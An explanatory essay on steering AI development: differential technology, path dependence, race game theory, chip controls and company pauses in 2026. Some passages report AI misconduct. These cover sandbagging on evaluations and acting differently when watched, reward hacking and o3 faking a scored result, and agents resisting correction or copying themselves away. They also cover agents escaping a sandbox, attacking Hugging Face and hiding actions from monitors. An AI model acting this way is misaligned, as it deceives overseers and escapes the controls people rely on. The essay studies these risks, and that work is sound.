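In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom largely agreed with determinists that a feasible technology with large commercial potential probably can't be stopped, at least in a world with many independent powers and limited surveillance. But he argued that people can affect how fast different technologies develop, and perhaps the order in which they arrive. He recommended *differential technological development*, or slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. For example, he wanted vaccines and sensors to arrive before new biological weapons.

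The order of inventions can matter even if people eventually invent everything. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, points out that vaccines did not have to come after long sea voyages. If they had come first, they could have prevented the epidemics that Europeans brought to the Americas. Quantum computers may one day break most of today's encryption, so cryptographers are now developing replacements before such computers exist.

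Sandberg also explains why it may be easier to speed up a protective technology than to stop a dangerous one. Suppose ten laboratories independently consider a dangerous project, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. Similarly, if ten funders independently consider a good safety project, and each has a 10 per cent chance of seeing its value, the chance that at least one supports it is also about 65 per cent. Having more independent actors raises both chances, so a ban is more likely to fail and protection is more likely to be funded.

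Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, in *Differential technology development*, consider AI a promising case for this approach. Governments could help by giving safety projects access to computing power, as *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) suggests. But Sandberg thinks the approach works best when a technology has simple, direct effects, and less well for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are mixed and hard to foresee. AI is about as general as a technology can be. For instance, training language models on human ratings grew partly out of safety research, but it also helped turn those models into popular products.

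Protective measures may also fail to keep up with AI capabilities. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about relying on defensive technology because such technology would have to work against every weapon of mass destruction that AI might help people make. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) warns that automated AI research could speed up capabilities more than safeguards, and that institutions may need years to respond in any case.

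People who accept the principle can still disagree about whether to slow AI. In 2002 Bostrom wanted superintelligence early, because he thought people would have to face its dangers eventually and it could help them with other dangers, such as self-replicating nanomachines. Someone who thinks superintelligence is the greatest danger would want to delay it. Nielsen (2024) treats the matter as a problem about institutions, above all how to make markets reward developing technologies in the safer order.

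### The example of solar power

In *Technocalvinism*, Drago uses the idea of differential development to argue against Barnett and colleagues. He named their view after John Calvin's doctrine that God decides who will be saved before they are born, because he thinks their view lets people speed up a harmful technology without feeling responsible. He adds that Mechanize itself practises differential development by trying to bring full automation forward before anyone has built competitive alternatives.

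His main precedent is renewable energy. Governments subsidised solar power for decades while it could not compete with coal. According to Sandberg, the price of solar panels has fallen by about 20 per cent with each doubling of total shipments. At that rate, ten doublings reduce the price to about 11 per cent of its starting level (0.8¹⁰). The early subsidies therefore helped make later panels cheaper.

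Renewables supplied about a third of the world's electricity in 2024, not close to half as Drago claims, and most of the world's energy still came from fossil fuels. The precedent shows that people can make a safer substitute competitive, but doing so took about half a century, and fossil fuels continued to cause damage in the meantime.

Drago wants AI that makes people more productive instead of replacing them. He suggests personal models that each serve a single user, and powerful systems for narrow problems, such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes. He co-founded a company that builds personal models, so he has a commercial interest in the argument, as Mechanize has in the opposite one. He admits that he cannot guarantee success.

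He thinks researchers have unusual power to change direction because so few of them can advance the field. By his account, Meta offered one researcher a billion dollars and had to raise the offer by about half before he accepted. If researchers like him refused to work on full automation, companies could not easily replace them just by spending more. But offers that large also give researchers a strong incentive to do the work, and they will lose this power if AI systems learn to do their jobs.

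### Why agents might displace tools

Barnett and colleagues illustrate their case with cleaning. A person with a vacuum cleaner has to be in the room, so better tools can only make her faster. A factory could build a thousand robots that clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. They expect AI to assist workers while its abilities are limited, and then to replace them.

According to Taproot Edmonton, Sutton said in 2023 that a tool cannot become an agent by chance. If he is right, somebody has to decide to make agents, but that is no reason to think companies will hold back if the work is profitable. Since 2023 they have deliberately turned chatbots into agents, largely because customers wanted agents, as Barnett and colleagues would have predicted.

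However, the cleaning example only shows that people will pay for machines that work without supervision. A cleaning robot can do that without planning for next year or caring whether it is switched off. The commercial pressure for long-term goals comes from other jobs, such as running a company or a research programme, where an agent has to pursue an aim for months and deal with obstacles. What the agent wants also matters most in these jobs.

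In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed an alternative called "Scientist AI", which would explain the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories to explain the available observations, and another would use those theories to answer questions. Both would keep track of uncertainty, so if two theories fitted the evidence equally well, the system would give weight to both instead of confidently picking one. It would have no goals for how the world should be. Scientists could ask it which drug is most likely to work, then run the trial themselves.

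Anyone with access to such a system could turn it into an agent. A short program could query it for the action that would most increase a company's profits, carry out that action, record the result and query it again. Someone would again have to do this deliberately, but it would take little work. The safety of the design therefore depends on who can use the system and for what.

Bengio and his colleagues also want to use the system to supervise agents. It would estimate the chance that a proposed action causes serious harm and block the action if the chance were too high. The limit would have to be very strict for an agent that acts often. If an agent took 1,000 actions a day, each with an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of causing serious harm, the chance of serious harm at least once that day would be about 10 per cent.

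Agents may also be better at learning. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that a system that can choose what to try next will learn faster than one that must wait for data. Scientist AI could recommend experiments, but it would have to wait for people to run them. Nobody has yet shown that a system of this kind can match the best agents, so we don't know how much performance, if any, designers would give up by choosing it.

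### Pólya's urn

Whether early choices like these have lasting effects depends on what kind of process AI development is. In a *path-dependent* process, the outcome depends on what happened along the way. The mathematician George Pólya studied a simple example, in which an urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely.

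The first draw is equally likely to be red or black. If it is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one black, so the chance of red on the next draw is two thirds. The chance of drawing two reds in a row is therefore ½ × ⅔, or one third. The chance of two blacks is also one third, which leaves one third for one of each. In general, after *n* draws, every number of reds from 0 to *n* has the same probability, 1/(*n* + 1).

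The share of red balls eventually settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Early draws matter most. The first draw moves the share from a half to two thirds or one third, while the hundredth moves it by less than one percentage point. Someone could raise the expected final share from 50 to about 67 per cent by adding one red ball at the start. Adding it once the urn held 500 balls of each colour would raise the expected share by only about 0.05 of a percentage point.

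A small change to the rule removes the path dependence. If each drawn ball goes back with a ball of the opposite colour, the share of red always approaches a half, because the added ball is more likely to be of whichever colour is behind.

Barnett and colleagues would presumably choose a third urn, in which red stands for agents and has a built-in advantage. Suppose that drawing a red ball adds two more reds, while drawing a black one adds one more black. As long as the urn starts with at least one red ball, the share of red approaches 100 per cent. But if it starts with one red ball and 99 black ones, and each colour grows at its average rate, the urn will hold nearly 20,000 balls before half of them are red. Someone who adds black balls at the start can delay this outcome considerably but cannot prevent it.

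AI development resembles both Pólya's original urn and the one with the advantage. Successful designs attract researchers, money and specialised chips, which make them more successful still. Neural networks gained a great deal because the graphics chips that companies had developed for video games suited them better than some rival approaches. The order in which methods became prominent also seems fairly accidental. In the 2010s the most celebrated systems were agents that learned to play games. Language models that mostly answered questions then drew the most attention, and companies have since been turning those models into agents.

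The leading companies now build fairly similar systems. This could be because one design is best, as in the urn where one colour has an advantage, or because companies copied whoever was ahead, as in Pólya's urn. It is hard to tell which from a single history. Unsupervised work is probably valuable enough commercially that companies will eventually build agents to do it. Customers seem much less likely to force companies towards one particular answer about what those agents should refuse to do, or how readily they should let people correct them. If several answers sell about equally well, the ones companies choose early could last.

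### What training can change

Designers can choose an agent's character only if their training methods reliably affect it. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, reported an experiment on this in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They looked for *covert actions*, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters for its task. In one test, models learned that their developers would not release them if they did too well at chemistry, and some gave wrong answers on purpose.

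OpenAI trained versions of its models o3 and o4-mini to consider a short set of principles against deception before acting. In 26 tests that differed from the training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini.

The trained models also wrote more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test. When the researchers altered this reasoning, the models took fewer covert actions if they thought they were in a test and more if they did not. Part of the improvement may therefore disappear when models do not think they are being tested. The rates come from situations that researchers designed to tempt the models, so they do not show how often the models deceive people in ordinary use.

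Training can also change a model's character in ways that nobody intended. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and did not mention them. They then asked it selected questions unrelated to code. About a fifth of its answers were harmful or hostile, and some recommended that AIs enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. Training on the same code did not have this effect when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

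This is strong evidence that designers' decisions matter, since a few words of context made the difference between a hostile model and a normal one. It is weaker evidence that designers can choose the result, because the researchers had not expected it. If designers can't predict the effects of their decisions, they can influence what kind of agent they build but can't yet reliably choose it.

### Choosing what to reward

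The problem may be harder for the kind of agent Sutton wants to build. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, and Sutton predict that a new generation of agents will gain superhuman abilities mainly by learning from their own experience instead of human data. Silver and Sutton propose taking rewards from measurements of the world, such as profits, exam results or energy use. If a user asks for help getting fit, the system might reward the agent according to her heart rate, sleep and step count. It would also ask how satisfied she was and adjust the mix of measurements in response, so a little human feedback could guide a great deal of learning.

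Steven Byrnes, who works full time on the alignment of such agents, agrees that they are coming but thinks this plan would fail. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he gives examples of how an agent could earn the reward without doing what the user meant. An agent rewarded for her step count could attach her step counter to a paint shaker. One rewarded for her Spanish exam results could bribe the examiner. If the reward depends on her satisfaction, the agent could threaten her until she says she is satisfied. Adjusting the mix of measurements does not help if every available mix rewards something dangerous.

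Developers usually deal with such problems by switching the agent off, changing the reward and training it again. Byrnes expects this to work for a good while and to make a lot of money. He thinks it will fail once agents are good enough at planning to treat the developers' corrections as an obstacle. An agent might then behave well until it has copied itself somewhere the developers can't reach.

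An agent may also come to want something other than its reward. Byrnes compares this to people who refuse to try an addictive drug because they do not want to become addicts, although the drug would feel good. Some addicts even take medicine that blocks the pleasure. Most people would approve of these choices, but a designer who relies on reward to guide an agent has less reason to be pleased if the agent protects its present aims in the same way.

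Byrnes is less worried about today's language models, because they first learn to continue human writing and so pick up human habits, including kindness, without needing a reward for them. An agent that learns only from reward will imitate kind people only if doing so increases its reward. If he is right, how far to rely on human examples is one of the most important decisions designers make, and Silver and Sutton recommend the more dangerous option. Developers already use more reward-based training than they did a few years ago, and Byrnes sees some signs of worse behaviour as a result.

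There are reasons to be more hopeful. An agent that is still learning is too weak to threaten anybody and will get bad feedback if it annoys users, so it might learn to avoid coercion long before it could succeed at it. Companies also want to stop agents from cheating, because an agent that fakes its results is little use to customers. But people can penalize only what they notice, so the agent might learn to avoid getting caught. Byrnes's examples show that simple rewards would go wrong, but they don't show that every possible reward would. He thinks a good solution probably exists, though nobody has found one.

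He also rejects what he takes to be Sutton's view, that the only alternative to building superintelligence as fast as possible is a permanent world dictatorship that forbids it. People could build it later, or differently. For example, developers could reward an agent only for what it achieves within the next hour. It would then have much less reason to accumulate money or resist correction, but it would also be worse at the long-term planning that makes such agents valuable. If a safer design is this much less useful, a company that adopts it may lose customers to one that does not.

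### Selection among AIs

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that this kind of competition could shape AIs more than their designers do. Natural selection can happen without genes, as long as individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds leave more successors than others. AIs meet all three conditions, since developers build many versions, base new ones on old ones, and keep those that do best. If AIs that bend rules or make themselves hard to replace earn more money or influence, they will spread, even if no designer wanted them to.

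Bostrom had described a similar danger in an appendix to *Existential Risks*. He imagined a future in which some agents, which he called hobbyists, spend part of their resources on things with no economic use, such as play. Agents that spend everything on growth would gradually outcompete the hobbyists, and these growth-focused agents might not be conscious or value anything that people value.

Bostrom distinguished losing ground relative to others from losing it absolutely. Suppose hobbyists start with 99 per cent of all wealth and grow it by 10 per cent a year, while their rivals start with 1 per cent and grow it by 20 per cent. The rivals will catch up in about 53 years. By then the hobbyists will be over 150 times richer than at the start, so they may not mind, provided nobody takes their property. If the rivals' wealth grows by only 11 per cent a year, catching up takes about 500 years.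 A tax on the rivals could remove their advantage, but a society that imposed one would fall behind societies that did not. Bostrom therefore thought lasting protection might require a single authority at the highest level, such as a democratic world government.

Selection favours whatever the environment rewards, and for now people are a large part of the environment. People bred dogs from wolves by keeping the animals they liked. Customers who catch a model lying may well switch to another, and developers can retrain a model instead of waiting for a better one. There may also be little variation for selection to act on if a few companies supply millions of identical copies.

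Hendrycks accepts that people can influence selection, and he recommends building AIs with better motives and creating institutions that reward cooperation. His argument is strongest where buyers cannot see what they are selecting. People who choose the AI that reports the best results will sometimes choose the one that is best at faking them. For example, o3 faked a result by copying the answer from METR's scoring software. Selection will also get harder to direct if AIs start to choose and train other AIs.

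### Gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit, David Duvenaud and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose influence even if every AI did exactly what its user asked and none seized power or deceived anyone. They think economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. When AI can do the work, this need weakens, and so does people's ability to make demands.

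The changes could also reinforce one another. If companies run by AI earn most of the money, they can pay for political influence and persuasive media. Governments that depend on tax revenue from those companies may change the law in the companies' favour, which makes it harder for people to recover what they have lost. A manager could understand all this and still replace her staff with AI, because her company would fail if she did not.

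One reply is that people with loyal and highly capable AIs could defend themselves better, because their AIs could explain what was happening, read the small print and help them organise. This is partly why Drago wants personal models. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that advice does not create bargaining power. A worker with an excellent lawyer is still in trouble if nobody needs her work, and a large company would have far more AIs than she would.

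Mechanize's founders, by contrast, expect governments to share the wealth. Drago quotes a post in which they point out that rich countries already redistribute income on an enormous scale, although the wealthy would prefer them not to. In an earlier article, Barnett put the chance that human wages would fall below what people need to survive at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. Most people would then depend on investments, public payments or charity.

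Drago, like Keller, replies by pointing to how governments that live on oil revenue treat their citizens. Mechanize's founders cite Qatar as a success, but Drago thinks there are many more failures. Today's redistribution also developed in countries where governments needed workers and had to win their votes, so it is uncertain evidence about countries where nobody needs workers. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's article *Are humans becoming obsolete* lists four steps Duvenaud recommends: tracking the influence of AI, regulating it, strengthening people's ability to organise, and learning how to steer civilisation as a whole, which is more of a research problem than a policy.

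The oil states also suggest that timing matters. Norway was already a stable democracy with strong unions and an honest civil service when it found large amounts of oil in 1969, and its citizens have kept control of most of the proceeds. Countries that found oil before they had such institutions have usually struggled to build them later. If AI has similar effects, people are more likely to keep their influence by securing it while companies and governments still need them.

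## Whether companies and states can slow or direct AI development

A company that wants to build agents more slowly has to consider what its rivals will do. Companies might all prefer a slower pace and still hurry because each expects the others to. How hard it is to avoid this depends on what each company gains by racing when the others hold back.

### Two kinds of race

Suppose two laboratories must each decide whether to restrain themselves or race. The table gives one laboratory's payoff in two versions of this choice. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

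| | The other restrains | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain (both versions) | 4 | 0 |
| Race, in a prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 2 |
| Race, in a stag hunt | 3 | 2 |

In a *prisoner's dilemma* between two laboratories, each does better by racing, whatever the other does. If the other holds back, racing gives a payoff of 5 instead of 4, and if the other races, it gives 2 instead of 0. Both therefore race and get 2, although each would have got 4 if both had held back. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) says the leading AI companies are in this position.

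In a *stag hunt*, racing alone is worth only 3, perhaps because the winner would have to live with a dangerous system it had built in a hurry. The name comes from Rousseau's story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, though any of them can leave to chase a hare. Each laboratory does best by doing what the other does, so mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable once reached.

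In the stag hunt, a laboratory's best choice depends on the chance *q* that the other will hold back. Restraint is worth 4*q* on average, while racing is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 2 + *q*, so restraint is better only if *q* is above two thirds. A laboratory that thinks its rival is 60 per cent likely to hold back should race, even if it would much prefer that both slow down. More rivals make restraint harder if a single racer can spoil the result. If each rival has an independent 90 per cent chance of holding back, the chance that all of them do is 73 per cent with three rivals and 66 per cent with four, just below the two-thirds threshold.

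In the prisoner's dilemma, trust does not help, because a laboratory does better by racing even if its rival is certain to hold back. Inspection can help in both games. Suppose an inspector has an even chance of catching a laboratory that races in secret, early enough for the other to start racing too, so that both get 2. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing against a rival that holds back then yields 3.5 on average instead of 5, and the rival gets 1 instead of 0. Holding back is now the better choice if the other side is more than two thirds likely to do the same, which makes the game a stag hunt. In the original stag hunt, the same inspector lowers the threshold for holding back from two thirds to 40 per cent.

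Nobody knows the real payoffs, and people who disagree about the danger of AI will disagree about which game the companies are playing. An executive who expects superintelligence to be safe and very profitable will see a prisoner's dilemma, or no dilemma. One who fears losing control of it will see something closer to a stag hunt. Convincing evidence of danger could therefore change what companies expect to gain and make restraint easier, even without a treaty.

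### When speed costs safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. The teams choose how careful to be instead of just whether to race. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

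A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not care which team succeeds, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Armstrong and his co-authors look for a *Nash equilibrium*, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

The simplest case is one in which nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All the teams then choose the same level of safety, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, two things happen:

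1. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth *se*, so it gains *εse*/*μ*.
2. If it would have won anyway, its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster. This costs it *ε*/*n*.

In equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal, which gives

*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

or full safety if that comes to more than 1. With two teams, *μ* = 1 and the highest enmity, *s* is a half and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams it is 80 per cent. If enmity falls by half, two teams take every precaution and the chance of disaster is zero, while with five teams it is still 60 per cent. A larger *μ* also makes the race safer, because when skill matters more, a team gains less by skimping on safety.

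Surprisingly, disaster can become more likely when teams know more about capability. For two teams with the highest enmity and *μ* = 2, the paper's formulas give no chance of disaster if the teams know nothing about capability, 33 per cent if each knows its own, and 42 per cent if each knows both. A team that knows it is weak has to take risks to have any hope of winning, and a leader who can see a rival just behind will cut safety to stay in front. When enmity and *μ* are both low, however, it can be safer for every team to know all the teams' capabilities than for each to know only its own. Adding teams can also reduce the danger if capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that took risks.

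In the race model, harm comes from rivals knowing one another's capabilities. Inspection also gives rivals information about one another, but an inspector could confirm that a rival was taking the promised precautions without revealing how good its systems were. That would make an agreement easier to keep. In practice, companies advertise their capabilities themselves, since customers and investors want to know about them.

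The race model simplifies by assuming that teams choose their precautions once, that the first AI ends the race, and that safety work only slows a team down. But real companies lose customers when their agents cheat or break things, so some safety work pays for itself. The model is more useful for judging which changes would help than for estimating how likely a disaster is.

### What governments can use

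Controlling computer chips is the most promising way to slow or direct AI development. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* gives four reasons: large stocks of chips are easy to detect, sellers can refuse to supply particular buyers, regulators can count the chips, and very few companies make them. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of those chips.

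The United States already limits China's access to advanced chips, though it does so to stay ahead of China rather than to slow AI development everywhere. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened its limits, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. They now also cover chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese organisations can rent computing power. The best chip that China could buy with a licence was Nvidia's second-tier H200, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese companies were ordering few of them while they tried to build their own supply. He thought they were probably many years behind. If they succeed, the United States will have lost this means of control, partly because its limits encouraged Chinese companies to develop their own chips.

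Chip limits also weaken as researchers find ways to reach the same capability with less computing. If the computing needed fell by two-thirds each year, a system that once required 81 data centres would require only one after four years. A limit would therefore have to become stricter every year to remain effective.

Another approach is to make developers answer to a regulator before or after they release a system. The European Union's AI Act places special duties on developers of general-purpose models that carry "systemic risk", and presumes that a model does so if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties by demanding documents, testing models and fining companies up to 3 per cent of their worldwide revenue. For a company with revenue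 of 50 billion dollars a year, the maximum fine would be 1.5 billion, which it might willingly pay to avoid falling behind its competitors. The Commission can also order a model off the European market, which is a more serious threat. But both powers apply mainly to what companies sell in Europe, and a company could still use a model for its own research elsewhere.

In the summer of 2026, the American government showed that a state can act quickly without any such law. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic suspended its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers after officials found capabilities like those that had led to the restrictions on Anthropic. Barnett and his co-founders allow for such delays, but the episode counts against the idea that governments cannot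 keep up with AI companies at all.

Other ways of slowing or directing AI development depend on audits. In a 2026 pilot, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's internal systems. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that they found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards on its products, but they had not verified the fixes. Outsiders can evidently find problems that a company has missed, but they need continuing access to know whether those problems are gone.

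A treaty limiting AI development would need inspections across borders. Each government would want to check that the other was not training forbidden systems, without letting foreign inspectors copy its own secrets. Inspectors could count chips and compare a data centre's records with its electricity consumption, but they would still struggle to tell training from ordinary use. The United States and China have not announced any such inspections.

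### Sutton's objection to central control

Sutton opposes most of these measures. He thinks good things come from decentralised cooperation, in which many agents with different goals find ways to deal with one another. He distrusts central control because whoever has the power to decide who may build agents can abuse it, and because a policy based on fear makes enemies of people and machines that might have cooperated.

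The events of 2026 partly support him. *Fortune* describes the American restrictions as having few rules and little transparency, so companies could not easily know what would lead to a suspension or how to appeal. The tightened chip limits also make the second worry look reasonable. In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that the industry slow down while America kept restricting China's access to chips. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, which called the proposal an attempt to uphold Washington's "monopolistic hegemony". Even a reader who distrusts the newspaper can see the difficulty, because a plan in which everyone slows down and America stays ahead offers China less than the payoff of 4 from mutual restraint.

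Critics at home worry about a different abuse, because the company in the lead has an obvious interest in rules that keep everyone in their present positions. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial racing makes the risks worse. He writes that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable" because regulation shapes what companies find profitable. But he asks whether the industry should regulate itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

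These are better reasons to care about who makes the rules than to have no rules. An agreement among companies or states is a form of cooperation between agents with different goals. Sutton said in Singapore that people do not cooperate where it is not rational to do so. In a stag hunt, cooperation is not rational for a laboratory that trusts its rival too little, but inspection can make it rational. Sutton therefore has a reason, on his own account of cooperation, to want some of the institutions he distrusts.

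Power may also become concentrated if governments leave AI development alone. Alberto thinks two American companies dominate the most advanced work and that the rest will struggle to catch up. If one of them built a superintelligent agent it could control, that company might have more power than any regulator, and its directors would be unelected. Governments can also limit abuse of the rules by publishing their criteria, allowing appeals to courts, covering only the largest projects and setting an expiry date.

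Those safeguards work for a delay of a few years, or for conditions on how companies train agents. A permanent worldwide ban would be much harder to reconcile with Sutton's values. As computing gets cheaper, more people could break the ban, so the authorities would have to watch more people. His objection is therefore stronger against attempts to decide whether superintelligent agents ever arise than against attempts to influence when and how they arise.

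### What companies did in 2026

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities, but it dropped the promise in February 2026. Semafor reported that under the new policy Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. In a stag hunt, a company's credible promise to hold back whatever happens gives rivals a reason to hold back too, because they no longer have to guess what it will do, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it lets them gain by pressing ahead. Anthropic's decision suggests that it saw its situation as more like a prisoner's dilemma.

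In July, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies signed a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. They argued that no company or country can slow development alone, and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop technical and political tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz strongly supported the request in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and thought it also showed how frightened many employees were of what automated research might bring.

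OpenAI slowed some of its AI development after its agents broke into Hugging Face. The company's own account, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold and stopped many other uses of a coming model, Astra, until they met new security requirements. It wrote that the changes had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

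One of those costs is the computing needed to monitor models, which creates a trade-off like the one in Armstrong's race model. OpenAI now has automatic monitors watch its most capable models as they work, and estimates that this adds about 20 per cent to the computing those models use. A rival with the same chips and no monitoring could do about a fifth more of the same work. OpenAI also expects staff to stop what a model is doing after the most serious kind of alert, unless they can show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

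OpenAI ended the pause on 28 August by restarting its largest run, and began releasing Astra to selected customers on 3 September. The next day, the New York State Assembly (2026) website carried a letter calling on all the leading laboratories to set up a jointly negotiated and externally verifiable framework for pacing their work. The signatories thought AI was advancing too fast for governments to act in time, but they did not mean the framework to replace government action.

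Amodei published his own plan that month in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He gave two reasons for changing his mind about the pace of AI development. First, AI had begun to help build its successors, and progress had become much faster since roughly the summer. Second, the Hugging Face incident made him worry that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous agents. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Now that models were worth studying, he believed even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk.

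Amodei's plan has three parts. Companies would give independent evaluators the same access as employees, much as some bank supervisors work inside the banks they oversee. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Democratic governments would then try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access. Agreements between companies are harder, and Amodei noted that some would need government support because of legal obstacles. Competition law usually forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, since such agreements tend to hurt customers.

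Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised to accept evaluators, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with OpenAI and Anthropic, endorsed the call to slow down but said that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public.

OpenAI appears to have shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, in internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within the limits that people had set for it. Reuters reported this in late September, citing *The Wall Street Journal*. Withholding a model protects customers from it but does not protect anyone from accidents inside the laboratory. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, did so during a test.

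By then OpenAI had stopped training its most capable models for a second time. A model had reached an outside chatbot from an environment that was supposed to have no internet access, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI then had teams of its own agents look for ways out, and they found weaknesses in almost every service that still connected the training environment to the internet. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after stopping, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It decided to keep internet access blocked during training until it had adequate safeguards.

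### What one company's pause buys

OpenAI's two pauses lasted 25 days in total, about 7 per cent of the extra year that Amodei hoped for. If a rival is close behind, a pause by one company delays the rest of the field by less than the length of the pause. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, finds that a different AI company takes the lead about every seven weeks, and that open models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best models by about four months.

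If the leading company pauses, it can delay the first dangerous agent by no more than its lead over its closest rival. Suppose the leader would build such an agent seven weeks before that rival. A two-week pause would delay the first dangerous agent by two weeks, but a year-long pause would delay it by only seven weeks.

Epoch's figure counts how often the company with the best released model changes. This measures that margin only indirectly, because a rival that has just lost the lead may have a better model that it has not released. But with changes this frequent, few companies can have a large lead for long, so Anthropic's condition for pausing, a significant lead, may seldom hold.

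If all the leading companies paused together, open models would become the next limit on how far the pause could slow AI development. They are about four months behind the frontier and would catch up in about that time unless their developers paused too, though they might take longer without new models to learn from. Developers can build a cheaper model through *distillation*, which means training it on the answers of a better one. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wants to stop unauthorised distillation, which would make a joint pause by the leaders more effective.

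A company can reduce the danger of accidents in its own laboratory without waiting for others. OpenAI used both pauses to repair the environments its agents had escaped from, and those repairs are useful whatever its competitors do, but they address only part of the risk. If ten companies each had an independent 5 per cent chance of a serious escape in a year, the chance of at least one escape would be about 40 per cent. That total would fall only to 37 per cent if one company reduced its own chance to zero, but to 22 per cent if all ten halved theirs.

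This is one reason Amodei calls for laws as well as promises. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators. It would also set a pace for the most advanced development and impose speed limits to prevent AI systems from fully taking over the work of improving AI. He says Anthropic has started working with evaluators and has taken some voluntary steps towards the rest.

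Amodei also rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the risk depends on how carefully people build the systems, so they should ask how to build AI and not just whether to. If he is right, people can lower the chance *p* in the earlier worked example as well as estimate it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that careful work can achieve this. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but doubts that good procedures and moderate caution will be enough for superintelligence.

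Amodei still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because people would lose the benefits. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That is hard to reconcile with its policy of pausing only if it has a lead, unless he means that a company would stop if it thought the safety problem was impossible to solve, but not just because nobody had solved it yet.

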